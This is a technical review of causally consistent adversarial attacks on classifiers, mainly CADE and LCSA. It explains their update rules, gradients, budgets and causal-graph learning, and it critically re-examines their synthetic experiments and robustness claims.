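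Suppose the rejected applicants all earn degrees. They then become active on GitHub and look like any other graduates, so the classifier accepts them. But their autonomy is at most 0.55, and only those above 0.45 are now qualified, which is about 18% of them. The classifier is wrong about the other 82%, even though they all changed a real cause of the outcome and every other feature responded as it should. Their earlier inactivity was evidence of low autonomy, and that evidence disappeared when the degree made them active. If such applicants made up 20% of the data, a retrained model would reject all active graduates.

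This can happen even though p(y | x) is stable under interventions on parents, because here the choice of intervention depends on an effect of y. The same is true when an attacker inspects a record before deciding what to change. Computing each person's own chance of becoming qualified would reveal the problem, since it gives 18%, not 55%.

Advice to change effects usually works less well after retraining. In a test based on college grades, König and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of people who had followed such advice fell by nearly 80%, while improvement-focused advice remained as effective as before. They had made changing an effect the easier option, so the test doesn't measure how often people would choose it.

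### Loops, hidden causes and human judges

Over several years, open-source contributions are probably both a cause and an effect of skill. A model without cycles can represent this only if each variable has a date, so that skill this year affects contributions this year, which affect skill next year. A burst of contributions today would then fool a classifier of present skill, but might be good evidence for one that predicts skill in two years. Likewise, if a benefactor makes a distressed borrower's payment, the borrower is still in distress that month, but the payment may prevent a late fee that would have led to default. Time also complicates advice to applicants, since Freiesleben points out that an applicant may need five years to reach the recommended salary, and the bank may then reject them because of their age.

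Hidden causes can make the causal test give the wrong answer. Freiesleben suggests that pet owners might repay more often because they tend to have children and be more reliable. Buying a pet wouldn't make anyone more reliable, but if the data don't record reliability, an analyst may mistake the correlation for an effect of pets on repayment. The resulting causal model would predict better repayment for every pet added, so the test would treat the trick as a real improvement. A norm-bounded test, which keeps the old label, would at least count it as an error.

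Labels based on human judgements raise a different difficulty, because the judge sees the features. Suppose a bank trains its model on loan officers' past decisions instead of on repayment. Every part of the application that the officers considered is then a cause of the label. If they favoured applicants with pets, claiming two extra pets on an application could change what they would have decided. A classifier that changed its answer too would correctly predict the officers' decision but not repayment. Miller and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on strategic classification assumes that a person's features determine their true quality, a strong causal assumption made without causal language.

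Images have a similar ambiguity. The digit someone means to write determines the image, which determines the digit a reader sees, and either digit could be the target. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of their human labellers agreed on a new digit, so they counted their altered 3 as a 5. But if the target is the digit the writer intended, changing 20 pixels afterwards can't affect it, and the classifier that still outputs 3 is correct. Cai and colleagues' theory treats the target as a cause of the image, like the writer's intention, whereas people usually label image datasets by looking at the finished pictures.

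## Algorithms that carry a change through to its effects

CADE and LCSA both alternate between taking a gradient step that makes the classifier's answer worse and calculating what else has to change. CADE starts from a supplied causal model, then sets a few chosen variables and recomputes their effects. LCSA learns a causal model from the data and allows each feature its own shift.

### CADE's update

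Cai and colleagues write the causal model as

f(x) = Aᵀf(x) + u

where A holds the direct effects, u is the noise and f is an invertible function, in practice one that transforms each variable separately. After the transformation, every relation is linear. This form is more flexible than it looks. If f takes logarithms, for example, the debt-to-income ratio becomes log(ratio) = log(debt) − log(income), which is linear and has no noise. But each variable gets only one transformation. If income enters the ratio through its logarithm, it can't also enter a household total by plain addition, so the model can't represent both relations exactly.

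Recovering the noise takes one line of algebra:

u = (I − Aᵀ)f(x)

The attacker then changes the chosen variables, which gives a partly updated record x′, and recomputes the others. A mask m, with a 1 for each chosen variable and a 0 for the rest, keeps the two groups apart. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the update is

x_adv = f⁻¹( m ⊙ f(x′) + (1 − m) ⊙ (Aᵀf(x′) + u) )

A chosen variable keeps the value the attacker gave it, even if another chosen variable is one of its causes. Any other variable takes the value that its causes now imply, plus its original noise.

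One update moves a change along only one arrow of the causal graph. Suppose savings equal income plus noise, and investments equal savings plus noise. An applicant has an income of 50, savings of 30 and investments of 12, so the noise terms for savings and investments are −20 and −18.

| Step | Income | Savings | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| Set income to 55 | 55 | 30 | 12 |
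| First update | 55 | 35 | 12 |
| Second update | 55 | 35 | 17 |

The first update calculates investments from the old savings, so investments don't change until the second update. CADE therefore repeats the update as many times as there are arrows in the longest causal path. A single calculation with the inverse of I − Aᵀ would also work, but Cai and colleagues avoid it because the inversion adds error and computing time.

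CADE decides how far to move the chosen variables by computing the gradient of the classifier's loss at the current, fully updated record. It discards the entries for all other variables, takes a step, limits the change to the budget ε and runs the updates again. An attacker without access to any model's gradients can replace the step with random values and keep the rest of the procedure.

In the published pseudocode, this gradient measures only the chosen variable's direct influence on the classifier and leaves out the influence of the features that will change as a result. The attack can therefore change the variable in the wrong direction. Suppose a classifier's score is income minus twice savings, and the attacker wants to raise it. The direct gradient for income is +1, so CADE raises income. But each extra unit of income also adds a unit of savings, so the score falls by 1. FENCE has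 the same weakness when it follows the gradient of one representative feature. The problem doesn't arise if the chosen variable affects none of the classifier's other inputs, as can happen with a child of the target at the end of a causal path.

### The version for images

For images, CADE applies the same equations to latent variables. An encoder turns the image into a vector z, the attack changes some entries of z and updates the others, and a decoder generates the new image. The gradient passes back through the decoder, so the attacker learns how a longer shadow would affect the classifier without changing any pixel directly. The budget ε limits each latent variable to a share of its range but does not limit the pixels.

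The encoder, decoder and causal model come from DEAR, a system for generating images under interventions that Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*. DEAR trains all three parts together, along with a discriminator. This network learns to distinguish real pictures paired with their encoded variables from generated pictures paired with variables drawn from the causal model, while the other parts learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. Labels on some of the pictures tie each latent variable to a named property, such as shadow length.

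An attack needs that tie. If the variable for shadow length also carried some information about the pendulum's angle, lengthening the shadow would move the pendulum and change the right answer. Earlier methods assume that the latent variables are independent. Shen and colleagues prove that when the true properties influence one another, training under that assumption can favor an encoder that mixes them, even with labels. DEAR replaces the assumption with a causal model. It also has latent variables outside the causal graph for everything else in the picture.

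After an intervention, DEAR can either keep the noise or resample it. CADE keeps it, so it produces an altered version of the same scene instead of a new scene with, say, a longer shadow.

In this version, encoding and redrawing a picture loses some detail even if the attacker changes nothing, so a classifier may fail because of the redrawing. Cai and colleagues trained the encoder further to reduce this loss. In one of their pendulum attacks, the attacker sets the light's angle and the shadow's length and position, which are all the latent variables except the target. Because the mask fixes all three, CADE has nothing left to update before it draws the picture. The attack is therefore a feature-independent perturbation of the latent variables, and it can put the shadow where that light could never cast it.

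### How LCSA learns its equations

LCSA works on tables that mix numbers and categories. Zhou and colleagues train ten causal models, each on a different random resample of the data. In each model, a small neural network predicts every feature from its presumed causes. The network outputs a value for a numerical feature and a probability for each option of a categorical one. The squared errors on a numerical feature also give an estimate of its noise variance, which the likelihood score uses later.

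The networks have to learn the graph at the same time. A matrix W holds a weight for every possible arrow, and training minimises the sum of three things: the prediction errors, the absolute sizes of the weights, and a penalty for cycles,

−log det(I − W ⊙ W)

The penalty comes from *DAGMA* (Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar, 2022). For two features, it equals −log(1 − a²b²), where a is the weight on the arrow from the first to the second and b is the weight on the arrow back. The penalty is about 0.06 when a and b are both 0.5, and it falls to zero if either arrow is removed. In general, it shrinks only the weights of arrows that belong to some cycle.

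Bello and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles, provided that every eigenvalue of W ⊙ W is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Outside that region, the penalty can be zero even when the graph has obvious cycles. For example, if each of two features has an arrow to itself with a squared weight of 2, the determinant is (−1)² = 1 and the penalty is zero. Within the region, the penalty's gradient never pushes the weights towards the edge, which helps an optimiser that starts inside stay there.

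The penalty doesn't determine which arrow of a cycle to remove. In the example, dropping either a or b brings the penalty to zero, so the choice depends on which direction predicts better.

After training, Zhou and colleagues keep the strongest tenth of the weights in each model and delete the rest. For the phishing data, which has 63 features, this leaves about 390 arrows, or an average of six into each feature. The number of arrows depends on the size of the table, not on how many real relations it contains. The same rule would keep one or two arrows in a table with four features, but each of their synthetic datasets has three or four arrows, so they may have used a different rule for those.

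The number of features is also a practical obstacle. The malware data has 24,222 features, so there are nearly 600 million possible arrows. For this dataset, Zhou and colleagues limit each feature to 150 candidate causes and approximate the matrix inverse used to compute the penalty's gradient.

### The ripple rule

LCSA gives every feature j a shift νⱼ of its own. The total change in the feature is

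δⱼ = νⱼ + average over the models of [ f̂ⱼ(new parents) − f̂ⱼ(old parents) ]

where f̂ⱼ is the network that predicts feature j from its parents. Zhou and colleagues call the second term a "structural ripple". LCSA works through the features in causal order, so each feature's parents already have their new values and one pass is enough.

The rule preserves the noise without computing it explicitly. The noise in feature j is the original value minus f̂ⱼ(old parents), so adding δⱼ to the original value gives the new prediction plus the old noise plus νⱼ. For numerical features and a single model, this is the additive intervention that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use, with ν in place of Δ.

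When LCSA averages ten models, disagreement among them can shrink the effect of a change. Suppose that six models have an arrow from income to savings and four have the reverse. LCSA chooses a common order, here with income first, and ignores arrows that go against it. If the effect in each of the six models is 1, raising income by 5 raises savings by 3 instead of 5. The averaging does filter spurious arrows, as Zhou and colleagues say, but it also weakens a real effect whenever some of the models miss it. Their analysis assumes that the combined graph has no cycles, but combining ten graphs without cycles can create one.

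Categorical features need a further approximation because a gradient can't move someone from "renter" to "owner" in small steps. During the search, LCSA allows mixtures such as 70% renter and 30% owner, and gives the classifier a weighted average of the classifier's internal representations of the two options. When a change ripples through to a categorical feature, LCSA adds the change in that feature's predicted probabilities to its mixture.

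LCSA's result can differ from a proper counterfactual. In the earlier example, an applicant opens a savings account if income plus noise exceeds 40, with the noise spread evenly between −20 and 20. The chance of having an account is therefore 75% at an income of 50 and 30% at an income of 32. If the income of an applicant with an account drops from 50 to 32, LCSA subtracts the difference of 0.45 from 1 and gets 0.55, which rounds back to having an account. But only 40% of the noise values that fit the original record would still lead to an account at the lower income.

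### What the ripple does to the gradient

Each feature's total change depends only on its own shift and the shifts of its direct and indirect causes, so the matrix J of derivatives ∂δⱼ/∂νᵢ is lower-triangular when the features are in causal order. Its diagonal entries are all 1, because νⱼ enters δⱼ by addition and none of the feature's parents depends on it. In a linear model, J is the matrix (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ from the formula for the counterfactual neighbourhood.

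By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for the shift νᵢ is

∂L/∂νᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ (∂δⱼ/∂νᵢ) · ∂L/∂xⱼ

where the sum runs over the descendants of feature i. PGD uses only the first term.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' synthetic models, x₂ = 2x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁, apart from noise. Raising x₁ by 1 raises x₂ by 2 and x₃ by 2.5, so

J = [ 1, 0, 0 ; 2, 1, 0 ; 2.5, 1, 1 ]

with semicolons between rows. Suppose that the classifier's loss responds only to x₃, with a gradient of 1. PGD sees the gradients (0, 0, 1) and changes x₃ alone. LCSA's gradients are (2.5, 1, 1), so it shifts all three features, and x₁ most of all. After a step of size 1, the features have moved by 2.5, 6 and 8.25.

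The descendants' gradients can also cancel the direct one. In the linear model from the theory of where to intervene, the regression has a weight of −½ on the co-parent and ½ on the child, and the child rises one for one with the co-parent. LCSA's gradient for the co-parent is therefore −½ + ½ = 0, which is correct because changing the co-parent would not change the prediction. CADE instead uses the direct gradient, −½.

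Zhou and colleagues argue that the ripple helps the attack escape local optima and gradient masking, where the classifier's gradients are too small or misleading to guide an attack. This can be true for a single feature, as when x₁, which had no gradient of its own, received one from x₃. The argument is weaker for the whole record. A triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal is always invertible, so LCSA's gradient is zero exactly where PGD's is, and the ripple can't help if the classifier's gradients vanish for every feature. Without budgets, the two attacks also have the same local maxima, because rewriting δ in terms of ν doesn't change the surface they climb.

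LCSA changes the route of the search by moving related features together, which may lead it to a better maximum within 20 steps. It can also take longer steps. In the example, a step of the same nominal size raised the loss by 8.25 instead of 1 (on a linear approximation). Some of LCSA's advantage over PGD could therefore come from step size, so a fair test would tune the step size separately for each attack.

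J's invertibility also means that large enough shifts can produce any change in the numerical features, as with the counterfactual neighbourhood. The ripple makes consistent changes easier to find, but only the likelihood budget penalizes inconsistent ones.

### Enforcing the likelihood budget

LCSA runs for 20 steps. During the first four, it ignores the likelihood budget and only tries to fool the classifier. After that, it maximises

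L − λψ − (ρ/2) · max(0, ψ)²

where L is the classifier's loss and ψ is the amount by which the rise in the violation score exceeds the budget γ. The multiplier λ acts as a price on each unit of excess. It starts at zero, and after every step LCSA adds ρψ to it, without letting it fall below zero. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints.

Zhou and colleagues set ρ to 0.5. If the score is 0.4 over budget, the squared term adds a penalty of only 0.04. But the multiplier on the excess rises by 0.2 at each step while the score stays that far over budget, so after five steps it reaches 1 and adds a further penalty of 0.4. A fixed multiplier would have to be right from the start, because a value that is too low permits violations and one that is too high stops the attack from making progress.

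The penalty weight may not settle within sixteen steps, so LCSA checks the result directly. It rounds each category to its most probable option and accepts the record only if it still fools the classifier and stays within γ. The published algorithm runs this check after every step, so a success partway through counts even if later steps undo it.

After rounding a categorical feature, LCSA doesn't update the features that depend on it. Suppose the search ends with an applicant who is 60% employed and 40% self-employed, with an income adjusted to match that mixture. Rounding changes the applicant's status to employed but leaves the income as it was. The record fails the likelihood check if the resulting mismatch is large, but it can pass if the mismatch is small.

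### Where each budget applies

CADE limits the deliberate change and then propagates it, whereas LCSA propagates the change first and then projects the total change back within ε. The order makes a large difference when effects are bigger than their causes. The table uses the same three-feature model, a budget of 0.1 and an initial shift of 0.1 in x₁.

| Procedure | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Change in x₃ |
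|---|---|---|---|
| CADE, limit on each chosen variable | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| LCSA, limit on each feature (L∞) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LCSA, limit on total length (L₂) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Largest consistent change from x₁ under the L∞ limit | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

CADE's record is consistent, but x₃ has changed by 2.5 times the budget for x₁. A norm-bounded attack with the same ε couldn't produce this record, so the same ε doesn't limit the two attacks equally.

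Under the L∞ limit, LCSA clips the changes in x₂ and x₃ and breaks the relations it has just enforced. With x₁ up by 0.1, x₂ should have risen by 0.2. The L₂ limit does less damage, because LCSA shortens the whole change by one factor, and in a linear model a shortened consistent change is still consistent. In a curved model, it is only approximately so. (As printed, the L₂ formula would shrink each feature separately, which amounts to clipping, but the budget that Zhou and colleagues define is for the whole change.)

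LCSA calculates the violation score after the projection, so the score includes any violations that clipping causes. In this model, where the noise has a variance of 0.01, the two broken relations add about 0.6 to the score of an average record. If that exceeds γ, the rising penalty pushes the search towards smaller shifts, such as the one in the last row. If γ is large enough, the inconsistent record is acceptable.

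For categories, LCSA's projection only requires that the proportions stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A complete change of category therefore doesn't seem to use any of the norm budget, and only the likelihood budget discourages it.

### What each attack has to know

CADE needs A and f as inputs. Cai and colleagues say that obtaining the generating process remains an open problem, and they leave attacks with partial causal knowledge to future work. For images, DEAR learns the strengths of the arrows, but it must be given a graph that contains all the true arrows and perhaps some extra ones, or at least the causal order of the variables. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adds that DEAR requires access to all the causal variables. Physics provides the graph for a pendulum and its shadow, but people have to argue for a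 graph of facial features.

LCSA avoids this requirement by learning from observational data, but such data often can't determine the direction of an arrow. Suppose income affects savings and savings affect investments. Then income and investments are related, but independent among people with the same savings. The same pattern appears if every arrow points the other way, or if savings cause both of the others. According to *On the Role of Entropy-based Loss for Learning Causal Structures* (2021), methods that rely on such patterns can narrow the graph down only to a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences.

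Extra assumptions can settle the remaining directions, as in the search for the target's children, but the cycle penalty alone can't. *On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* (2020) lists, for example, the assumption that the equations are linear and every variable has normal noise of the same variance. Bello and colleagues directly assume that the data and the chosen kind of model determine a unique graph.

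Prediction error is an unreliable guide to causal direction because it depends on units. Suppose income has a variance of 1, and savings equal income plus independent noise of variance 1. The correct model, in which income causes savings, has squared errors of 1 for income and 1 for savings, a total of 2. The reversed model has the higher total, 2.5, with errors of 2 for savings and 0.5 for income. If income is recorded in units half as large, its values double. The correct model's total becomes 4 + 1 = 5, and the reversed model now has the lower total, 2 + 2 = 4.

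For any two linearly related features, squared error favors the arrow from the one with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. This gives the right answer when all the noise variances are equal, because an effect then varies more than its cause. Zhou and colleagues scale features to the range 0 to 1, which generally destroys that equality. If they train the causal models on the scaled data, a few very high incomes could squeeze the rest into a narrow band, reducing the variance of income and influencing the arrow's direction. Resampling the data ten times doesn't remove this bias, since all ten models share it. Nonlinear relations may give LCSA's networks more information about the direction.

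The approach that LCSA builds on has had this difficulty from the start. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018) introduced learning an acyclic graph by continuous optimisation instead of searching through graphs one by one. On measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in immune cells, where the accepted graph has 20 arrows, its method produced a graph with 16 arrows and 22 errors, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows. An older search method also made 22 errors, and a graph with no arrows would have made 20. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) compares the method's graphs for original and standardised data, and argues that the method's output is a compact description of the data that needn't represent causes.

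LCSA's graph also leaves out the label, although the label may be a cause of several features. If financial distress leads people both to miss payments and to take payday loans, a model without distress will tend to link the two effects directly. Suppose each effect equals distress plus noise, and distress and both noise terms have a variance of 1. Least squares then gives a coefficient of ½ from one effect to the other. When the attacker lowers missed payments by 1, the model also lowers payday loans by ½, although paying a bill wouldn't undo a loan. Cai and colleagues avoid this by including the label in the causal model.

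An arrow that points the wrong way in the causal graph affects the two attacks differently. If CADE's model wrongly has savings causing income, it raises the salary of an applicant who inherits money, and no later step corrects the error. LCSA's ripple makes the same mistake, but its likelihood budget may hardly change. In the linear model of income and savings with normal noise, both directions describe the same joint distribution, so they assign every record the same score. The wrong arrow changes the route LCSA takes through the permitted records, but not which records are permitted. This makes LCSA's budget less sensitive to a wrong graph than CADE's counterfactuals, but it also means the budget provides less assurance that a change followed the true causes.

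## Experiments on numerical data with known equations

Checking directly whether an altered record obeys the equations behind a dataset requires knowing those equations. Cai and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues therefore tested their attacks on data they generated from their own equations. Cai and colleagues asked whether propagation makes an attack stronger. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the altered records departed from the true equations, including when the attack relied on a wrong causal model.

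### SynMeasurement

The dataset that Cai and colleagues call SynMeasurement has eight variables:

A = u_A
P1 = A + u_P1
P2 = A + u_P2
y = P1 + P2 + u_y
CP = u_CP
C1 = CP + 4y + u_C1
C2 = C1 + y + u_C2
D = C1 + C2 + u_D

The noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The target y has parents P1 and P2, children C1 and C2, and a co-parent CP. A and D are outside y's Markov blanket.

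Four models predict y from the other seven variables: a linear regression, a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and an adversarially trained version of each. Cai and colleagues attacked CP alone, C1 alone, and C1 and C2 together, letting each attacked variable move by 5% to 50% of its range. They ran every attack once with propagation and once without, and measured the model's root-mean-square error. None of the attacked variables causes y, so the attacks don't change its true value and any added error is the model's mistake.

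With propagation, attacking the co-parent had no effect on any model. Both attacks on children greatly increased the error, and changing C1 alone increased it nearly as much as changing both children. Both attacks were also stronger with propagation than without. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because unchanged descendants counteract the attack.

### What the best linear predictor shows

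The equations contain three separate estimates of y. P1 + P2 has an error variance of 1, (C1 − CP)/4 has an error variance of 1/16, and C2 − C1 has an error variance of 1. The best predictor weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the weights are 1, 16 and 1:

ŷ = (P1 + P2 − 4·CP + 3·C1 + C2)/18

The predictor gives no weight to A and D, and its root-mean-square error on unaltered data is 0.24. The table shows how each attack affects the predictor, where η is the change in the first variable and η′ is the change in C2.

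| Variables changed | Shift in ŷ with propagation | Shift in ŷ without propagation |
|---|---|---|
| CP by η | 0 | −4η/18 |
| C1 by η | 4η/18 | 3η/18 |
| C1 by η and C2 by η′ | (3η + η′)/18 | (3η + η′)/18 |

Raising CP by η also raises C1 and C2 by η, and the effects cancel because −4 + 3 + 1 = 0. Proposition 2 predicts this result for a co-parent.

Raising C1 alone makes the record inconsistent, because the change in C1 − CP suggests a higher y while the change in C2 − C1 suggests a lower one. Propagation also raises C2, which removes the inconsistency and makes the attack a third stronger.

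That advantage depends on the sign of y in the equation for C2. If C2 = C1 − y + u_C2 instead, the best predictor becomes (P1 + P2 − 4·CP + 5·C1 − C2)/18. Raising C1 by η then shifts the prediction by 4η/18 with propagation and by 5η/18 without it, so propagation weakens the attack. Without propagation, the record has a high C1 and an unusually low C2 − C1, and both are now evidence of a high y. SynMeasurement therefore shows that propagation can strengthen an attack, but not that it generally does.

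The formula also explains why attacking one child worked nearly as well as attacking both. The standard deviation is 10.7 for C1 and 13.3 for C2. If their ranges are in the same proportion, changing both by the full budget shifts the prediction only 6% further than changing C1 and updating C2.

However, when the attacker sets both children, CADE keeps both values and can update only D. D has no weight in the best predictor, so by the formula propagation should make no difference, but Cai and colleagues found a gap.

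The most likely explanation is that the trained models gave D some weight. D is almost exactly C1 + C2, so a model loses almost no accuracy by moving a weight of 0.01 from each of C1 and C2 to D. An attack that then changes C1 and C2 but leaves D unchanged loses about 10% of its effect.

An additive intervention, the kind Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use, would also produce a gap. C2 would rise by its own shift plus the shift passed on from C1, for a total effect of (4η + η′)/18. But attacking both children would then be about 31% stronger than attacking C1 alone, which fits less well with the finding that the two attacks were competitive.

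### How large the changes were

Setting budgets as a share of each variable's range favors attacks on the children. The co-parent CP has a standard deviation of 1, so the child C1 can move about ten times as far for the same percentage. Without propagation, the co-parent attack does shift the best predictor's output, but only about an eighth as far as the attack on C1 does. The comparison between co-parent and child is therefore convincing only because the co-parent attack has zero effect with propagation, at any budget.

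The attack budgets were also large for the two adversarially trained models, which were trained against PGD with a budget of 0.1. If the range of C1 covers six standard deviations, the smallest attack moves it by 3.2. Even if Cai and colleagues first rescaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1, the smallest attack moves C1 by 0.3, three times the training budget. These models' failures are therefore weak evidence about how well adversarial training works against attacks of the size used in training.

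This experiment compares one deliberate change with and without its consequences. It doesn't include an ordinary norm-bounded attack on all seven inputs, so it doesn't show that a causal attack is stronger than PGD. With the same percentage budgets and y held fixed, the norm-bounded attack would shift the best predictor's output about 22% further than the propagated attack on C1. It could also find the propagated record, because the changes in C2 and D fit within their own budgets.

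### Four synthetic graphs

Zhou and colleagues generated 10,000 records from each of four small causal models, using 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Every record has four numerical features. Leaving out the noise, the equations are:

- Chain: x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁ and x₄ = tanh(x₃), with x₁ spread evenly from 0 to 2. Despite the name, x₁ also affects x₃ directly.
- Collider, where two causes share an effect: x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = sigmoid(x₃), with x₁ and x₂ standard normal.
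- Confounder, where two effects share a cause: x₂ = 3x₁, x₃ = exp(x₁) and x₄ = 2x₃ + 1, with x₁ spread evenly from −1 to 1.
- Cyclic: x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.3x₄, x₃ = tanh(x₂) and x₄ = 0.5x₃, with x₁ spread evenly from −1 to 1.

The noise has a variance of 0.01. It is additive except in the last two equations of the cyclic model, where it multiplies the result.

Zhou and colleagues judged the altered records by their structural consistency error, the average squared difference between each feature's value and the value its true equation gives without noise. Features without parents presumably add nothing. An unaltered chain record has an average error of about 0.0075, because three of its four features have noise. If an attacker moves x₃ by 2.5, half its range, and changes nothing else, that feature alone adds about 1.6 to the error.

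The table shows robust accuracy followed by average consistency error, under an L₂ budget of 0.5 on features scaled from 0 to 1. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Graph | PGD | CaFA | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 12.5% / 1.42 | 18.7% / 0.80 | 8.3% / 1.59 | 13.9% / 0.14 |
| Collider | 25.4% / 2.15 | 31.8% / 1.05 | 19.5% / 2.28 | 16.2% / 0.11 |
| Confounder | 18.6% / 1.92 | 25.3% / 0.95 | 14.8% / 2.01 | 16.7% / 0.08 |
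| Cyclic | 22.4% / 2.06 | 29.8% / 1.47 | 18.7% / 2.15 | 15.3% / 0.64 |

LCSA had by far the lowest consistency error on every graph. CaFA, which mines rules from the data, came second, with roughly half PGD's error on three of the graphs. Adv-VAE, which searches a generative model's internal representation, had an error only about 7% to 11% below PGD's.

LCSA's records still departed from the equations much more than real records do. On the chain, their error of 0.14 is nearly 20 times that of unaltered data. If that error is spread evenly over the three features that have equations, each feature typically differs from the value its equation gives by 0.43, which is more than four standard deviations of the noise.

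Consistency weakened LCSA somewhat on the chain and the confounder, where CAPGD fooled the classifier more often. On the collider and cyclic graphs, LCSA had the lowest accuracy and the lowest error. The ranking of LCSA and CAPGD was the same on all four graphs under an L∞ budget of 0.5.

LCSA can use only records that PGD and CAPGD may also use, so wherever LCSA reduced accuracy more, the other two attacks must have missed stronger examples that were available to them. With four features, a fairly fine grid search could find nearly the strongest example for each record, which would show how much of the difference comes from the search and how much from the constraint.

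### The labels in these tests

The label in each synthetic dataset is a function of the features. For example, a record in the chain dataset belongs to class 1 if x₃ + log(x₂ + 1) ≤ 1 and to class 0 otherwise. The features in the rule are therefore causes of the label, and an attack that changes them can change the correct label.

The noiseless record with x₁ = 0.5 has x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1.25 and x₄ = 0.85. The sum in the rule is 1.94, so the record is in class 0. If an attacker lowers x₁ to 0.2 and updates the other variables, the record becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.46). The sum is now 0.84, so the record belongs in class 1.

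This change fits within the budget and obeys every equation. A classifier that switches to class 1 is right, but the test counts the switch as a successful attack because the test keeps the old label. By a rough calculation from the equations, about a third of the chain's records can change class within the budget while obeying the equations. Robust accuracy on the chain therefore counts some correct responses as errors. The problem also affects PGD, but it matters more for LCSA, which is meant to follow the equations. SynMeasurement avoids the problem by attacking only variables that don't cause the target.

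Zhou and colleagues also don't name the classifier they attacked on these datasets or report its accuracy on unaltered records. That accuracy matters because the classes are unbalanced. Only about 12% of chain records are in class 1, so a classifier that always predicted 0 would be right about 88% of the time, and no attack could change its predictions.

The cyclic results have a more basic problem. The printed rule puts a record in class 1 if x₃x₄ ≤ 1. But x₃ is rarely much above 1 in size and x₄ is about half of x₃, so the product is usually below 0.5. Nearly every record is therefore in class 1, and a classifier trained on these labels should predict class 1 almost everywhere. Accuracies of 15% to 30% under attack are hard to reconcile with that, so the experiment probably used a different rule. Until the rule is clear, the cyclic graph is weak evidence that LCSA can do best on both measures.

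The cycle in the graph is also weak. The feedback from x₄ changes x₂ by only about 0.15 in a typical extreme case, while x₂ ranges from about −2 to 2. LCSA has to remove an arrow to put the features in causal order. If it removed the arrow from x₄ to x₂ and got everything else right, this would add only about 0.01 to the consistency error, so LCSA's error of 0.64 must come mostly from something else, perhaps from removing a more important arrow.

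### When the causal model is wrong

Zhou and colleagues then damaged LCSA's causal model for the chain, collider and confounder graphs in three ways. They added random noise to its equations, deleted arrows and reversed arrows.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised robust accuracy on the confounder graph from 16.7% in the main experiment to 22.2%. Zhou and colleagues say the attack weakens substantially only when the noise standard deviation exceeds 0.4. They compare this with an average residual of about 0.12 in their learned models and describe a safety margin of nearly four times, although 0.4/0.12 is about 3.3.

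The residual may also be a poor measure of how wrong a learned model is. If it was computed on these datasets, most of it is noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 and would remain even with a perfect model.

With 40% of the arrows deleted from its causal graph, LCSA still lowered the confounder classifier's robust accuracy to 29.5%, but PGD lowered it to 18.6% without any causal model. LCSA was more sensitive to missing arrows on the chain, where it remained strong only with up to about 20% of them deleted. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, since PGD uses no causal gradients and still reached 12.5% on the chain. A damaged model also gives wrong likelihood scores, so LCSA may have rejected examples that would have fooled the classifier.

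With reversed arrows in the confounder graph, LCSA still fooled the classifier on most records, keeping robust accuracy below 35%. But its consistency error rose to 9.2, from 0.08 without the reversals. That is almost five times the error of PGD (1.92), which ignores causes altogether. Zhou and colleagues conclude that LCSA doesn't need a flawless causal model, but this is true only if the attack's records don't have to obey the true equations.

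(An error of 9.2 also seems too large for the stated budget. By a rough calculation, a change of length 0.5 in the scaled features could produce at most about 7.5, even for the most exposed records, so this test may have applied the budget differently.)

An attacker who learned the wrong graph from real data would have no such warning, because computing the consistency error requires the true equations, and the success rate could still look acceptable. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, separate these outcomes in research on advice to rejected applicants. Their method searches for one action that would reverse the decision under every causal graph that fits the data, then checks it against the equations that generated the data.

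In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 cases, their strict method found an action in 341 cases, and 251 of those actions worked. A looser version, which let an action fail under some of the graphs, found one in 436 cases, but only 184 worked. Counting only the recommendations would make the looser version look better. LCSA could adopt a similar check by requiring an altered record to meet the likelihood budget under each of its ten models. It currently averages the models' scores, so a good score from one model can make up for a bad one from another.

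Li and colleagues also give an example in which the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under either graph fails under the other, but setting both savings and debt works under both. Setting both children in SynMeasurement has the same advantage, since the result no longer depends on the arrow between them. But the causal model then has less influence on the altered record.

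### Data with almost no noise

The reversal test probably overstates the error that would result if LCSA learned a wrong arrow by itself. In the confounder model, x₂ = 3x₁ with very little noise. If LCSA learned the reversed equation, x₁ = x₂/3, raising x₂ by 3 would raise x₁ by 1, and the new values would still satisfy the true equation. The large error in the test suggests that Zhou and colleagues reversed arrows without refitting the equations.

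If the data had more noise, a model that learned a causal relation backwards would produce a noticeable consistency error. Suppose that savings equal income plus noise, and that income and noise each have a variance of 1. Least squares in the wrong direction gives income = ½ × savings. If an attacker raises savings by 1, the wrong model raises income by ½, which leaves a gap of ½ in the true equation. A low consistency error on nearly noise-free data therefore shows that LCSA learned how the features vary together, but not that it learned which ones are causes.

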